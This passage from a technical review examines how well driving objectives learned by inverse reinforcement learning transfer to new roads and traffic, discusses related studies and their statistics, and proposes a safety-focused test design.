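If the weights differ between situations, a program can learn to adjust them. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, built such a system on the Volkswagen planner from their earlier work. They had found that a single set of weights generalised poorly, because staying in the middle of the lane matters on a straight road, but drivers cut curves somewhat. A neural network takes as input the features and steering actions of all the paths the planner has just generated, and sets 15 weights for the next planning cycle. Averaging over the last few cycles prevents abrupt changes in the weights.

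The researchers compared the network with three simpler designs. The first used a single set of weights throughout. The second learned several sets and inferred which mixture of them fitted the moment. The third had a set fitted to each kind of situation and was told which kind it was in. The data came from three drives around the exhibition centre in Hamburg, with some stretches used for training and others for testing. During training, the network cut the expected distance to the human path by 78%, compared with 74% for the mixture and 60% for the single set.

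| Test situation | Network's distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| Sharp curves | 21% less than the mixture, similar to situation-specific weights |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% less than the mixture, similar to situation-specific weights |
| Stopping and starting at lights | similar to the mixture, 13% less than situation-specific weights |
| Following a lane | more than both |

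The last row is the most relevant to highways because lane following is the situation most like motorway driving. The simpler objectives did better there. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this partly to the network, which varied its weights more than an easy situation required. They also switched off the prediction of other road users' intentions, so the results don't show how well the objectives handle gaps in moving traffic.

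Adjustable weights also weaken the main reason for inferring an objective, which is that a fixed trade-off between speed and comfort can be used to predict driving on new roads. A network that can set new weights for every situation can fit almost any behaviour in the training data, and the quality of its weights on a new road depends on how well it matches that road to a familiar situation. A cloned policy has the same weakness. Keeping the weights fixed and adding the missing feature would often be better. For instance, an objective that penalises distance from the lane centre less on sharper bends could cover both straights and curves with one set of weights, and a developer could still understand it.

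### Following an automated car

The presence of automated cars may change how people drive. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He looked for this effect in Waymo's recordings. They extracted 264 stretches in which a person followed an automated car and 1,376 in which a person followed another human driver, each at least 15 seconds long. They call the roads highways, but the average speeds were only about 32 to 39 km/h.

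They first sorted the drivers into a calmer and a more aggressive group and fitted the intelligent driver model to each stretch. In both groups, desired headway and maximum acceleration differed significantly depending on who was in front. Five of the ten comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, but only one, for the aggressive group's headway (p = 0.003), would remain significant after the usual strict correction for multiple comparisons.

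The size of the effect also depends on the sorting. The last row below combines the two groups according to their size.

| Average time headway | Behind an automated car | Behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer drivers | 2.75 s (89 drivers) | 2.69 s (892 drivers) |
| More aggressive drivers | 2.24 s (112 drivers) | 1.98 s (358 drivers) |
| Both groups | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

Drivers in each group kept a longer headway behind automated cars, but the overall averages are almost the same because 56% of drivers behind automated cars were classed as aggressive, compared with 29% of those behind other cars. Wen and colleagues grouped drivers separately for the two kinds of lead car, so "aggressive" may not mean the same thing in both columns of the table, which therefore does not establish that people leave automated cars more room.

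Wen and colleagues then used IRL to recover rewards for drivers following automated cars. At 12 to 16 m/s, the calmer drivers appeared to prefer going slightly slower than the car ahead. Gaps simulated with these rewards were off by about 20% of their typical size, compared with 26 to 27% for the intelligent driver model. This advantage is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the version of each learned model that did best on the test data.

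They also report good results on NGSIM, but they refitted the models to 1,076 NGSIM stretches and tested them on 269 others. This shows that the method works on a second dataset, but not that an objective learned from one dataset works on another. They could use their data to test transfer by learning a reward from people following human drivers and using it, unchanged, to predict how people follow automated cars. Worse predictions would be a reason not to rely on an objective learned from all-human traffic when an automated car estimates what the driver behind it will do.

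### Unfamiliar roads

Wu and colleagues ran the clearest test of transfer to new roads. They trained four methods on their two American roundabouts and applied them unchanged to merging sites with a different layout. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual paths.

| Method | Free driving, familiar / new road | Merging, familiar / new road |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.21 / 0.74 m | 0.066 / 0.072 m |
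| Single best path | 0.29 / 0.89 m | 0.14 / 0.17 m |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 / 0.90 m | 0.14 / 0.16 m |
| Neural network | 3.73 / 46.70 m | 1.53 / 4.69 m |

The objectives with a few hand-picked features transferred much better than the neural network, whose free-driving predictions were far from the road users' actual positions. This supports the idea that preferences about speed and comfort transfer better than what a network learns from 80 tracks, though a larger dataset might narrow the gap.

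When cars drove freely, even the best objective's error was three and a half times as large on the new road. In merging, the error hardly grew, and the difference of 6 millimetres could easily be chance. Interaction may constrain drivers so much that almost any reasonable weights produce the same path. A car on a highway also has to choose which gap to aim for, but the test leaves this out because the program is given the goal.

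How an objective scales its features affects how well it transfers. Huang and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top speed is 20 m/s in the rush hour on US-101 and 50 m/s on a German motorway. A weight of 2 on speed is then worth 0.1 points per m/s in Los Angeles, but only 0.04 in Germany if an engineer rescales the feature there. Speed would then count only 40% as much relative to comfort, even though the weights are the same. Wang and colleagues instead divide speed by the driver's desired speed, which still makes sense under another speed limit. They ran their merging simulations with limits of 60, 80 and 100 km/h.

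Neither group tested its weights on highway recordings from another country. Applying the US-101 objective to the German highD recordings would be a demanding test, because the traffic changes from congested to fast and drivers must normally overtake on the left, whereas on US-101 they overtake on either side. The objective has no feature for the side of overtaking, so a planner using it on a German motorway would pass on the right whenever that scored better, unless its designers added a separate rule against it.

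Another option is to adapt the weights using a few examples from the new road. Meta-learning trains a program on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Such a program needs a separate test, in which researchers should report how many local examples it received, exclude the drivers who supplied them, and compare the result with weights fitted from scratch to the same examples. Otherwise, they cannot tell transfer from ordinary learning on the new road.

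### Why a close match to the recorded path does not mean safe driving

A program can match the recorded path more closely than another and still be less safe. Suppose a driver follows 22 metres behind another car, both at 25 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and the braking values used earlier, the RSS distance is 20.5 metres. A program that follows at 20 metres is off by two metres, and one that follows at 26 metres is off by four. The first has half the error by the usual measure, but only the second keeps a safe distance. If the human driver was too close, a program must also be too close to get a perfect score.

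A rare failure also has little effect on the average error, even if it involves something as dangerous as a car pulling out in front of a truck. If one path in 1,000 ends 30 metres from where it should, the average error rises by three centimetres, which is less than the difference between many competing methods.

In the playback simulation that Rosbach and colleagues used for training, the car returns to the human's recorded position after every planning cycle. Errors therefore cannot build on each other as they would on the road, so playback cannot test whether IRL handles compounding errors better than cloning.

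### A better test

A sound test would keep the learned objective fixed, including its weights, feature definitions and scaling constants, and let the car drive in different traffic. The planner may still look for new manoeuvres, but the researchers may not refit anything, or adjust the simulation to suit the policy, after seeing the results.

The comparison should include a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations, with the same information about the road and the same safety filter. If only one program has the filter, the test measures the filter's effect. Testing both programs without the filter as well would show how often each relies on it. The comparison should also include an objective with the same features but equal weights, to show how much the human data contributed.

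Researchers should first change one feature of the traffic at a time, so that they can identify the cause of any failure. They could raise the speeds, shorten the gaps, add trucks, make other drivers less willing to yield, or slow the left lane until the right one is faster. They can then combine these changes. The simulated drivers should follow different formulas from those the car uses to predict them. Researchers could, for example, fit the simulated drivers to recordings from a different country and check that they brake and yield about as often as real drivers there.

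The main results would be the number of times the car lost a safe distance and the number of collisions, per 1,000 kilometres or manoeuvres. Losses of safe distance when the car cut in should be counted separately from those when another driver cut in on it. The researchers should also report hard braking forced on others, missed exits and travel time, because a car that never leaves the right lane would otherwise score best.

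Wang and colleagues came close to this when they kept the weights fixed and added reckless drivers, but their test lacked a conventional cloned policy and an independent simulator.

Losses of safe distance are frequent enough to count. Distinguishing a rate of 40 per 1,000 merges from a rate of 20 with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 merges with each program. Distinguishing two collisions per 10,000 merges from one takes about 235,000 merges with each. A simulator can run that many, but at such low rates the result depends heavily on how realistically the simulated drivers behave in the last second before a crash.

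The results might look like this, with invented numbers of lost safe distances per 1,000 merges:

| Program | Familiar traffic | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 20 | 80 |
| Learned objective | 25 | 40 |
| Same features, equal weights | 30 | 42 |

Cloning would be the better choice in familiar traffic. In new traffic, the planner with the inferred objective fails to keep a safe distance half as often as cloning, as supporters of inferred objectives expect. But the planner does nearly as well there with equal weights, so most of the advantage would come from the engineers' choice of features and design of the planner, and very little from the recorded driving.
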